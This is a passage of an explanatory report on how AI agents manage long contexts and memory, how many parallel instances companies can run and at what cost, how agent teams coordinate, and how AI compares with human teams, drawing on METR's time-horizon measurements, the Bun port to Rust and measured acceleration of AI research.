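These models are all older than GPT-6 Astra, and current models probably do better, given how fast the MRCR scores rose. But the difficulty depends on the complexity of the task as well as the length of the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, among others, on texts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several did quite well on the easier versions of the tasks, but performance collapsed for all of them as the tasks became more complicated.

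AI systems can also handle long documents by dividing the work among agents with small context windows. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a small model trained to do this with agents that could each see only 8,000 tokens. The questions were about totals over many entries. GPT-5.4, which received each document whole, did better on short documents, but the small model matched it once the documents exceeded 40,000 tokens. However, adding up entries is easier to divide into parts than a task such as noticing that a maintenance log undermines a witness.

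### What summaries lose

When a long job fills the model's context window, the software usually has the model write a summary and continue from that, which engineers call compaction. If 200,000 tokens of work become a summary of 5,000, the summary is a fortieth as long as the original. Most of what is dropped is useless, such as the output of tests that passed, but the model has to choose what to keep before it is clear what the rest of the job will require. According to OpenAI, compaction can leave out details about why a fix failed or how a component behaves. If the summary omits why a fix failed, the agent may well try it again.

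Repeated compaction makes this worse, because each new summary is based on the previous one. If each round keeps 90% of the details that will matter later, about 35% remain after ten rounds.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alternative in its coding agent, Codex. The model keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and it can search earlier windows for requirements or test results missing from those notes. Omitted details are therefore no longer permanently lost, but the model will recover them only if something prompts it to search.

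How the software running a model handles memory can matter as much as the choice of model. The programmer Simon Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the default software for ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a model copes with unfamiliar environments. With software that preserved its reasoning between requests and compacted longer conversations, it scored 99.9%, and the cost fell from $26,000 to $19,000.

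Teams of AI agents also have handovers. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a lead agent started a new helper for every subtask, and each helper used tokens to learn about the problem. Teams whose members kept their context throughout reached the same accuracy sooner and with fewer tokens. Copying an instance together with its memory would spare the copies this initial learning, but their memories diverge as soon as they work on different things.

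### Learning from experience

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, counts an agent as learning continually if it uses its past work and the feedback on it to update its saved state, its weights or both. As of late 2026, deployed agents mostly update their saved state. As far as companies have disclosed, the weights of the leading commercial models don't change until the next release.

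Agents can improve considerably by saving notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that agents with fixed weights can learn from feedback from their ordinary work. The lessons they stored also helped other models, so an organisation could pass one agent's experience on to its other agents. Newer models seem to make better use of notes. When Anthropic let its models keep files while playing the card game Slay the Spire, the files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's.

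Notes can convey only what somebody can write down, and much of what an experienced surgeon or negotiator has learned is hard to put into words. Genewein and colleagues add that watching someone else's decisions is sometimes not enough to learn how to make them. A log may show that an agent stopped a training run but not what made it suspicious. Notes can also deteriorate. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026) cites a paper by Zhang and colleagues titled "Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs".

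Changing a model's weights could in principle give it skills that it can't write down, but training on new tasks can make it worse at old ones. *Physical AI* (2026), which deals mainly with robots, therefore recommends tracking every version of the model and repeating old tests after each change. If a model learned every day, the company running it would have to repeat the tests daily or rely on results from a version it no longer uses.

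Today's AI systems can consult far more text than any human team, but they don't learn from working on a project the way a human expert does, and notes only partly make up for this.

### Checking a result that depends on thousands of details

Suppose the AI in the commercial dispute concludes that the goods cannot have arrived before 10 March, and cites 1,400 passages. At two minutes each, a reviewer needs about 47 hours to check them all. Skipping this would be risky, because Anthropic's expert testers found that Mythos 5.1 almost never invents a citation but occasionally misrepresents what the cited work concluded, an error that only someone familiar with the field is likely to notice. A reviewer who has confirmed all 1,400 passages still has to judge whether together they support the conclusion, while holding only about four chunks in mind at a time.

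People normally manage many details by finding a simpler idea that covers them, such as "every document from the port is a week late". Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by N. Lawrence that people form such abstractions because they can take in and pass on so little information. Machines without that limit may not need the same abstractions and may never form them. Training on human writing gives models many human concepts, but Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether that is enough. An AI that can work directly with 1,400 passages has less reason to look for the simple idea its reviewer needs, unless somebody asks for it.

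How much the reviewer has to remember also depends on what the AI claims. If it reports a contradiction between page 212 and page 1,904, the reviewer can confirm it in a few minutes by reading those two pages. If it reports that the file contains no contradictions, a reviewer working alone would have to read all 2,500 pages and remember them well enough to notice a conflict. Five reviewers who split the file could finish in a day, but for four out of five contradictions, no single reviewer would have read both passages.

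## Running many copies at once

AI companies can start thousands of instances of a model within minutes and run each one for a few dollars an hour. In experiments so far, a small team of instances often gets better results than one working alone, while a team of a hundred mostly gets the same results sooner. The speedup is much smaller than the increase in instances, because they wait for one another, duplicate work and make the same mistakes.

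### What copying gives that hiring does not

Hiring an expert takes weeks or months, and the newcomer then has to learn the project. Starting another instance of a model takes minutes at most, provided there are spare chips to run it on. Every instance also has the same skills. A company can't hire a duplicate of its one outstanding compiler engineer, but if its model is good at compilers, it can put a thousand instances to work on them and stop them all when the job is done.

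Genewein and colleagues point out that a computer can copy an AI's memory as well as its code. After an agent has spent a week learning a codebase, its operator could make fifty copies with the same knowledge. With current commercial models, this mostly means giving each new instance the text in the first one's context window. Providers keep a processed version of recently read text, called a cache, and charge less for reusing it. Claude Opus 5.5 reads cached text for $0.20 per million tokens, according to Franzen, so giving a new instance 200,000 tokens of background costs 4 cents.

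Instances can also pool what they later learn. If they are identical, each can compute how its weights should change based on its own experience, and all can then adopt the average change. A thousand surgeons could not combine a week's experience in the operating theatre this way. For now, companies pool experience this way only in training, and deployed instances are limited to sharing notes.

### How many instances can run

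The number of instances a company can afford is its hourly budget divided by the hourly cost of one instance. Take the agent that repaired a program in 67 minutes. It writes 500 tokens per turn and each turn lasts 40 seconds, so it gets through 90 turns an hour. Suppose that its context window holds 100,000 tokens on average and that each turn adds 1,500 new ones, including its own text. At the prices Franzen reports for Opus 5.5, an hour costs $3.38:

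| Item | Tokens per hour | Price per million | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 45,000 | $20 | $0.90 |
| Rereading cached text | 9,000,000 | $0.20 | $1.80 |
| Adding new text to the cache | 135,000 | $5 | $0.68 |
| Total | | | $3.38 |

More than half of the cost comes from rereading the context, so an agent with a shorter context would be much cheaper. Running this agent round the clock costs about $81 a day, or $30,000 a year. It works 4.2 times as many hours as an employee, so the hours in one human working year cost about $7,000. A budget of $1 million a day would pay for about 12,000 instances. The ten thousand agents that OpenAI ran for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem would have cost about $3 million at these rates, but they used an unreleased model whose cost is unknown.

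A company with its own chips can estimate how many copies it could run at once by dividing the chips' total output by the average output of one copy. The agent above averages 12.5 tokens per second because it spends most of its time waiting, so a data centre that could produce 10 million tokens per second could run 800,000 such agents. The 10 million figure is invented, since companies don't publish their capacity. Long contexts reduce capacity because the chips have to hold each agent's text in memory.

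*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) estimates that the "AI population" could grow about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. The tenfold figure is based largely on prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04.

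Genewein and colleagues note that prices can fall faster than the underlying costs because providers compete. Their own cautious growth estimate combines yearly gains of 1.5-fold from better chips, 2.5-fold from higher spending and threefold from better algorithms, or about tenfold in total. They cite MacAskill and Moorhouse for faster growth. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a finding by the research group Epoch AI that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year, which is close to the 3.75-fold combined gain from chips and spending.

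A population of instances that grows 25-fold a year is 625 times as large after two years, and one that grows tenfold a year is 100 times as large. Both figures assume that companies use all of the gain to run more instances of equally capable models. In practice, they use much of it for better models that think for longer, so the number of instances will probably grow more slowly.

### Independent attempts

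The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem and keep the best answer. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 87%

This helps only if something can pick out the right answer. Choosing one of the 100 at random succeeds 2% of the time, as before. Taking the most common answer may not help, since on average only two of them are right. A proof checker solves the problem completely for formal proofs. A less reliable test that accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones will, on average, let through about one wrong answer along with the two right ones.

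Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the gains from adding agents shrink in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, twelve tasks that a program could score, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, designing a structure and formalising a piece of mathematics. Each agent had 12 hours. Going from one agent to 20 produced 60–94% of the improvement produced by going to about 100.

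Statistics explains most of the gain from running many copies and keeping the best result. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before. If a model's attempts all score about the same, repetition adds hardly anything, even if the model is very good.

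### Shared errors

The 87% also depends on the attempts being independent. Copies of one model aren't independent, because they have the same weights and therefore the same gaps in knowledge and the same misconceptions. If the model wrongly believes that a certain function rounds up, a thousand copies are likely to write programs with the same fault. Randomness in how the model chooses words makes the copies' attempts differ, but it can't add facts the model doesn't know.

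Suppose the average success rate is 2% because the model has a 4% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the other half. A hundred attempts at each problem would then solve 98% of the first half and none of the second, or 49% overall, compared with 87% if every problem had a 2% chance. Ten thousand attempts would raise the overall rate only to 50%.

The same thing happens when copies vote on an answer or estimate a number. A standard formula treats n estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred copies are equivalent to about 4.8 independent estimators, and adding more copies can never raise that above five.

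*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a way to predict, from a small pilot run, how many of a team's agents will contribute independent evidence. The name comes from a finding in psychology that people pulling on a rope each pull less hard as the group grows. The pilot run yields two parameters for the prediction. Extra agents still help if one of these, β, is positive, but the team has reached a hard limit if β is near zero. The method separately measures how different the agents' answers are and how often the agents are right or wrong together. The second matters more for reliability, because agents can give many different answers that are all wrong.

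Human experts share errors too, especially if they went to the same universities, but their different careers give them some variety. An AI team can get some of that variety by using several models or by giving its members different documents. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far near-identical instances can benefit from working together, as diverse human groups do. They note that specialists in today's AI teams are often just a general model with a different prompt. The same lack of variety limits copies that review one another's work.

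### Dividing the work

Copies can also work on different parts of a project. Amdahl's law applies here as it did to faster thinking, with the number of workers in place of the speed. Five workers can finish a job at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of it can be divided, 1.7 times as fast if half can, and 1.2 times as fast if a fifth can.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested this with jobs in which 90%, 50% or 20% of the work could run in parallel. Teams of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash wrote a library of mathematical functions, built a data-analysis pipeline and drew graphics in code. The researchers assigned the parts beforehand and ran each type of trial five times. Jobs with more parallel work generally gained more from larger teams, as the law predicts, although the results varied between models. A real project would probably gain less, because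 the agents would also have to work out who should do what.

How far a job can be divided isn't fixed. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine work as a technology. On this view, useful research effort is limited by the number of researchers or by this technology, whichever is scarcer. A laboratory that added a million AI researchers without a better way of organising them might gain very little.

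### What AI teams save on coordination

Brooks's law says that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The computer scientist Fred Brooks made this observation in 1975, after managing the development of a large IBM operating system. Experienced members have to stop and train the newcomers, someone has to divide the work again, and everyone has more people to talk to.

A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 people and 4,950 for 100. If every pair talks for 15 minutes a week, each person spends about two hours a week talking in the team of 10 and nearly 25 in the team of 100. Organisations avoid this by dividing people into smaller teams. With ten teams of ten, where only the leaders talk across teams, just 495 pairs need to talk. But information passing between teams then goes through several people, each of whom leaves something out.

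AI teams can avoid most of the training that new members need, because a new instance can start with a copy of an experienced one's context. Communication is also much cheaper. If 100 agents each read a 1,000-token report from every other agent, each agent reads 99,000 tokens for about 40 cents, and the whole round costs about $40. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could literally talk to every employee, so AI organisations would need fewer layers of management.

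The number of pairs of agents still grows with the square of the team's size. With 10,000 agents, the same round of reports would cost about $400,000, and each agent would have to read 10 million tokens, ten times what fits in its context window. A single chief agent could read 10,000 reports of 100 tokens each, which is more than any human manager could do. But 100 tokens leave little room for detail.

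Dividing up the work also remains a problem. The coding company Cursor had teams of agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Planning agents split the goal into smaller and smaller tasks, and worker agents carried them out. Two planners with no information about each other sometimes built the same thing in different places and in different ways. Planners that had this information blocked one another with competing edits. An earlier system had used one agent to resolve all the conflicts, and that agent became a bottleneck.

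Cursor's remedies were similar to those a human company might use. The agents recorded their decisions in shared design documents, a neutral agent settled conflicting edits, and every new agent received a short guide written by its predecessors. But the agents saved up to 1,000 sets of changes per second, too many for the standard software programmers use to track changes, so Cursor wrote its own.

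Dividing work between planners and workers also reduces what each agent has to keep in its context. Cursor explains that an agent working alone on a large task has to hold both the overall goal and the current detail, and tends to lose track of one. Separating the roles keeps the planner's context from filling with coding details and lets each worker use its whole context for one piece of the task.

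### Teams of different sizes and structures

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of using 100 agents: 100 working alone, ten teams of ten, and one team of 100. Team members could post and read notes on a forum, but had no roles or manager. The best of the ten teams scored 27% higher than the best of the 100 lone agents, averaged over the twelve tasks. In formalising a theorem named after the mathematician Lennart Carleson, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0.

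Results on another task, classifying the points in a network, show why small teams did well. A lone agent scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. Working together raises the average enough to outweigh having fewer attempts. The teams' actual advantage was 17%, somewhat more than this calculation predicts.

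A single large team makes only one attempt at a task. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8–30% on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried both. A team of 100 also scored lower than a team of 64 on all four. The researchers suggest that large groups tend to settle on one solution and stop exploring others.

Other experiments also found that adding agents doesn't reliably improve results. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents, each with a shared team memory, on 16 research tasks. Larger teams usually did better, but with one model, three agents beat five, and with another model, five agents overtook seven after about the fifth task.

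Researchers disagree about how much structure a team of agents needs. Wang and colleagues found that appointing a manager to assign the work made their teams worse, whereas Cursor's system relied on planners. The difference may be due to the task. Rebuilding a database involves thousands of separate parts that someone has to assign, while ten agents trying to speed up the same piece of code mainly need to know what the others have discovered. Anthropic has found that agents work well together when one uses another like a tool, making a clear request and getting a clear answer, but struggle as long-running peers without a clear hierarchy.

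Models are also learning to organise themselves. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, writes in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* that he was wrong to expect people to design AI organisations as carefully as they would build a company. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has said that the company now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them messaging tools. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work.

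*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaces the manager with a market. All of the agents run on the same model with different prompts, and each has some money. At every step, the agents that judge themselves suited to the situation bid to act, and the highest bidder wins. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward the step earns, so money flows back to agents that set up a later success. The system removes bankrupt agents and adds slightly altered copies of rich ones.

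The agents started with deliberate limits, such as access to only one tool each. On questions about company finances, the market's score rose from 45% to 60% after 30 training tasks, while a single agent with all four tools scored 45%. In designing how a chip should carry out its calculations, the market scored 39.3 on a combined measure of energy and delay, where lower is better, against 43.1 for a single agent using the same model. On mathematics problems, Qi and colleagues report a rise from 15.9% to 57.0%, ahead of the model's official score of 51.9% on its own. But that was the best run, and the average was 43.9%, which is worse than the model alone. The experiment is informative about how to organise agents, but it doesn't test whether a larger team is faster, because only one agent acts at a time.

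### Elapsed time against total tokens

Comparisons between teams and single agents can be misleading if the team uses more computing power. Claude Research, Anthropic's tool for searching and summarising sources, uses 3.75 times as many tokens with several agents as with one, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tested a team of a planner, an executor and a critic on simulated household tasks. The team used two to three times as much computing power as a single agent but only matched its score of 73.9%.

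Teams don't always save time either. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams with four or five workers wrote better programs than a lone agent but cost more and took longer. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), an AI "CEO" could hire up to eight specialists for a research question. With three minutes for research, the team did worse than a single agent, probably because planning and hiring used up much of that time. With five, ten or twenty minutes, it did better. The CEO had unlimited time to write its report after the research ended, so the test did not measure how soon the team could deliver an answer.

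Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, analysed the trade-off between speed and total tokens in September 2026 with a formula that economists use for human teams, as reported in Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. If one agent needs time T, n agents need T / n<sup>λ</sup>. The exponent λ is 1 if the work divides perfectly and 0 if extra agents don't help at all. Since all n agents run for that time, total token use grows by a factor of n<sup>1−λ</sup>. Ord estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as economists' estimates for people.

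| Agents | Speed-up, λ = 0.5 | Tokens, λ = 0.5 | Speed-up, λ = 0.7 | Tokens, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 5 times | 2 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 10 times | 25 times | 4 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 100 times | 630 times | 16 times |

The last row is probably too optimistic for most projects. Ord's formula has no upper limit, but if even 1% of a job can't be divided, extra copies can never make it more than 100 times as fast.

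If the work divided perfectly, the thousand AI engineers in the example would finish in a month what takes fifty people seven years. If both teams had the same λ of 0.5 to 0.7, the AI engineers would need about two and a half to four and a half months. They would still be much faster than the human team, partly because working round the clock brings a 4.2-fold gain without extra coordination.

It is not clear whether more agents can solve harder problems or only solve the same ones sooner. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5, going from one agent to ten improved results the most. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty within two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues from results like these that extra agents mainly make work faster. If ability grew with the number of agents raised to the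 power 0.1, doubling ability would take 1,024 times as many agents, and Naam thinks the evidence points to even weaker growth. Some forecasts of rapid AI progress assume instead that twice as many AI researchers produce at least twice as much research.

Evidence also suggests that a lone agent cannot catch up with a small team just by working longer. Understanding AI describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams outscored single agents that had plenty of time, and completed one task that the single agent never finished. When Wang and colleagues gave a lone agent 12 hours instead of six on the network task, its average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for six hours, at the same total cost, gained 5.4 points.

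There is little evidence on very large teams because the experiments are so expensive. Brown gives the ten thousand agents less than 10% of the credit for the Navier–Stokes proof and the rest to the model itself. He said a thousand agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not run that experiment.

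## How AI compares with human teams on large projects

By late 2026, AI was beating individual experts at many well-defined tasks, and in 11 days it had finished at least one software project that would have taken a small team about a year. But nobody seems to have given the same large project to an AI and to a human team and compared the results. The leading AI companies, which use AI heavily in their own research, report effects ranging from no clear speed-up to roughly double the pace.

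### METR's time horizon

The best-known comparison between AI and people comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve for the probability of success:

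P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time people need for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed at about 80% of seven-hour tasks and 21% of hundred-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The people average about five years of relevant experience but start with no knowledge of the particular project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone already familiar with the code would need less time.

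Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. METR's previous set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

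The trend is more reliable than the 27-hour estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's testers as a group were as unrepresentative as one tester typically is, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anything from 12 to 62 hours.

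Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

They also do worse in ordinary work. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, its agents' completion rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The curve above, with a horizon of 27 hours and a β of 1, would predict about 90% for a three-hour task. Naam concludes from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that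 forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in real research.

Some of the gap has other causes. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they may hand over harder ones as the models improve. The averages also cover a wide range, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to customers. Still, a test on a different employer's work had a similar result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

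### From 27 hours to 27 person-years

Suppose a project would take 27 engineers a year. That is about 56,000 hours of work, or 2,080 pieces of 27 hours each. An AI with a 27-hour horizon would fail at about half of the pieces on its first attempt. If a test reliably caught the failures and each retry had an independent 50% chance of success, only about two pieces would remain unfinished after up to ten attempts at each.

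METR's results suggest that trying again would help much less than this. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the same were true at 27 hours, the AI would fail at almost 700 of the 2,080 pieces however often it tried. Somebody would have to break those into smaller pieces or do them by hand.

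Somebody also has to divide up the project, decide how the parts should connect and notice when a change to one part affects another. METR's tasks leave out this work because each one is self-contained. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: none of METR's tasks involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. In a year-long project, though, a bad decision in the first week can spoil most of what follows.

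If METR's trend continued, the horizon would reach 27 working years after 11 doublings, or about 40 months, in early 2030. That horizon would describe a task that takes one person 27 years, not one that 27 people can finish in a year. It would also be impossible to time anyone doing such a task.

The horizon can also understate how well AI can handle large projects. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. Some projects that take a team years consist largely of such short tasks. An AI with a horizon of a day or less may be able to finish such a project if a good test catches its failures.

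### The Bun port

The port of Bun was such a project. Bun runs JavaScript programs and includes many of the tools that web developers use. It was written in Zig, where programmers must release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so mostly caused small memory leaks, in which a program keeps memory it no longer needs, but occasionally caused crashes. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of these mistakes. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how up to 64 instances of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did the port in 11 days.

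| | |
|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files |
| Elapsed time | 11 days |
| Cost | about $165,000 at list prices |
| Human part | one engineer planning the work and supervising the instances |
| Test of success | Bun's existing tests, with about a million individual checks |
| Human alternative | a small team for a full year (Sumner's estimate) |

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Bun's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other instances of Claude then went through the whole program to determine when it was safe to release each piece of data. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

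Two minutes into the first full run, the instances began undoing one another's changes, so Sumner had the instructions rewritten to forbid the commands responsible. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the output and had Claude change the process that produced any error. The project produced 6,502 commits, or saved sets of changes. In *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, kiriz traces 88 commits to Sumner's own computer, including decisions about architecture and the final merge.

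Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so the same ones could run on both versions. The Rust version has also been in daily use since 17 June as part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison inspected a copy of Claude Code and found signs that it contained the Rust version.

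Sumner's estimate of how long a human team would take doesn't look inflated, though it deserves some suspicion because Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner. Four engineers working 220 days each would have to translate about 600 lines a day, which is a demanding pace even for mechanical work. Compared with the year Sumner estimated for the human team, the AI was about 33 times as fast.

Token counts give a rough idea of where the speed came from. Willison quotes a total of 690 million output tokens. At the 62 tokens per second measured for the later Fable 5.1, one copy writing without a break would have needed about 129 days, so it might have finished in roughly a third of the team's year, not counting time spent waiting for programs to run. Running many copies shortened the work by at least another factor of 12.

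Most of this writing never reached the finished program. The port added just over a million lines, or about 10 million tokens at ten tokens per line, so the instances wrote nearly 70 tokens for every one they delivered. They used the rest to think, review and correct their work, which took far more writing than would be practical for any human team.

No instance could hold the whole program in its context window, but the written guide and the table of when to release data let each instance work on its own file while following the same rules as the others. The instances still took in 72 billion tokens of cached text, equivalent to reading the entire program over 13,000 times.

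The port suited AI unusually well. If four engineers would have needed a year, the average file represents less than six hours of human work, far below a 27-hour horizon. Getting all the files to work together was harder to divide, but by then the instances had error messages and failing tests to guide them. Nobody had to decide what Bun should do, because the old version already did it. Sumner also chose an almost literal translation and left making it read like normal Rust for later. A human team might have done some of that work during its year.

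### Other large projects of 2026

Stripe's one-day migration, which looks even more impressive, was also a change to existing code, and the time a team would have needed was again an estimate. Cursor's reconstruction of SQLite from its manual is closer to building something new, though the manual is a far better specification than most teams receive.

Genewein and colleagues mention a different kind of project, in which OpenAI's AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw would let an ordinary user take control of the computer. Few human teams could search so much code so thoroughly, but a search is easy to divide, since each instance can examine a different part of the kernel. METR gives searching for needles in a ten-million-word haystack as an example of work that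 takes a long time but isn't a long task as METR uses the term.

These projects show that AI can outperform a team when the goal is fixed and software can check whether it has been met. They provide little evidence about projects in which the team has to find out what to build, as most product teams do. For example, a start-up may spend a year discovering that its customers want a different product, and it has no test suite that could detect this.

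### Designing experiments

Research is a harder case because experiments are expensive, so researchers have to choose them well. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill in *TasteVal* (2026). They wrote eight new AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model or making a model resist misuse. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and at least two attempted each task.

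Experts and models had the same budgets of time and computing power. They proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote and ran the code for both. This removed the AI's advantage in writing programs quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn defined experimental taste as how efficiently a researcher uses computing power, so a researcher with twice the taste reaches the same score in half the time on the same hardware.

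Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task. If the best expert needed ten hours of experiments to reach a certain score, Opus 5.5 would need a little over four. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This is relevant to whether an AI that thinks fast can also save time on experiments. The earlier example of a 200-day materials project assumed an AI could halve the experiments, which now looks realistic for small AI experiments. The same may not be true of laboratory tests on materials, or of very large training runs, where a researcher gets few attempts.

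*TasteVal* compares AI with individual experts, not teams. It had 24 experts and eight tasks, so the best human attempt at each task was on average the best of three, which is good but not necessarily close to the best in the field. Three experts working together might have done better than any of them alone, for instance by talking each other out of a weak experiment.

The tasks also came with the problem already chosen. People still seem to be better at deciding which problems are worth solving, which is another part of research taste. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas together with Codex. One thought people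 still judge ideas better but was not at all sure how long this would last.

### What whole companies gain

If AI did everything that a research team does, only much faster, the companies that build it should be improving their models much faster than before. Their own measurements show smaller gains:

| Company | Measure | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
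| OpenAI | its own version of the same index | about 1.2 times |
| Google DeepMind | an internal capability index | no significant change |

The index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The rows are only roughly comparable because the companies use different versions and periods. OpenAI's figure compares its own progress since August 2025, 16.4 points a year, with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024.

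Four outside researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR considers a range of 1.3 to 3 times possible and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warns that the index used to measure improvement may exaggerate it because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

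Outsiders can't assess this conclusion properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying the details would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question METR's independence because it relies on Anthropic for access.

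In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR considers the polls very weak evidence and notes that individual productivity gains are not the same as company-wide gains.

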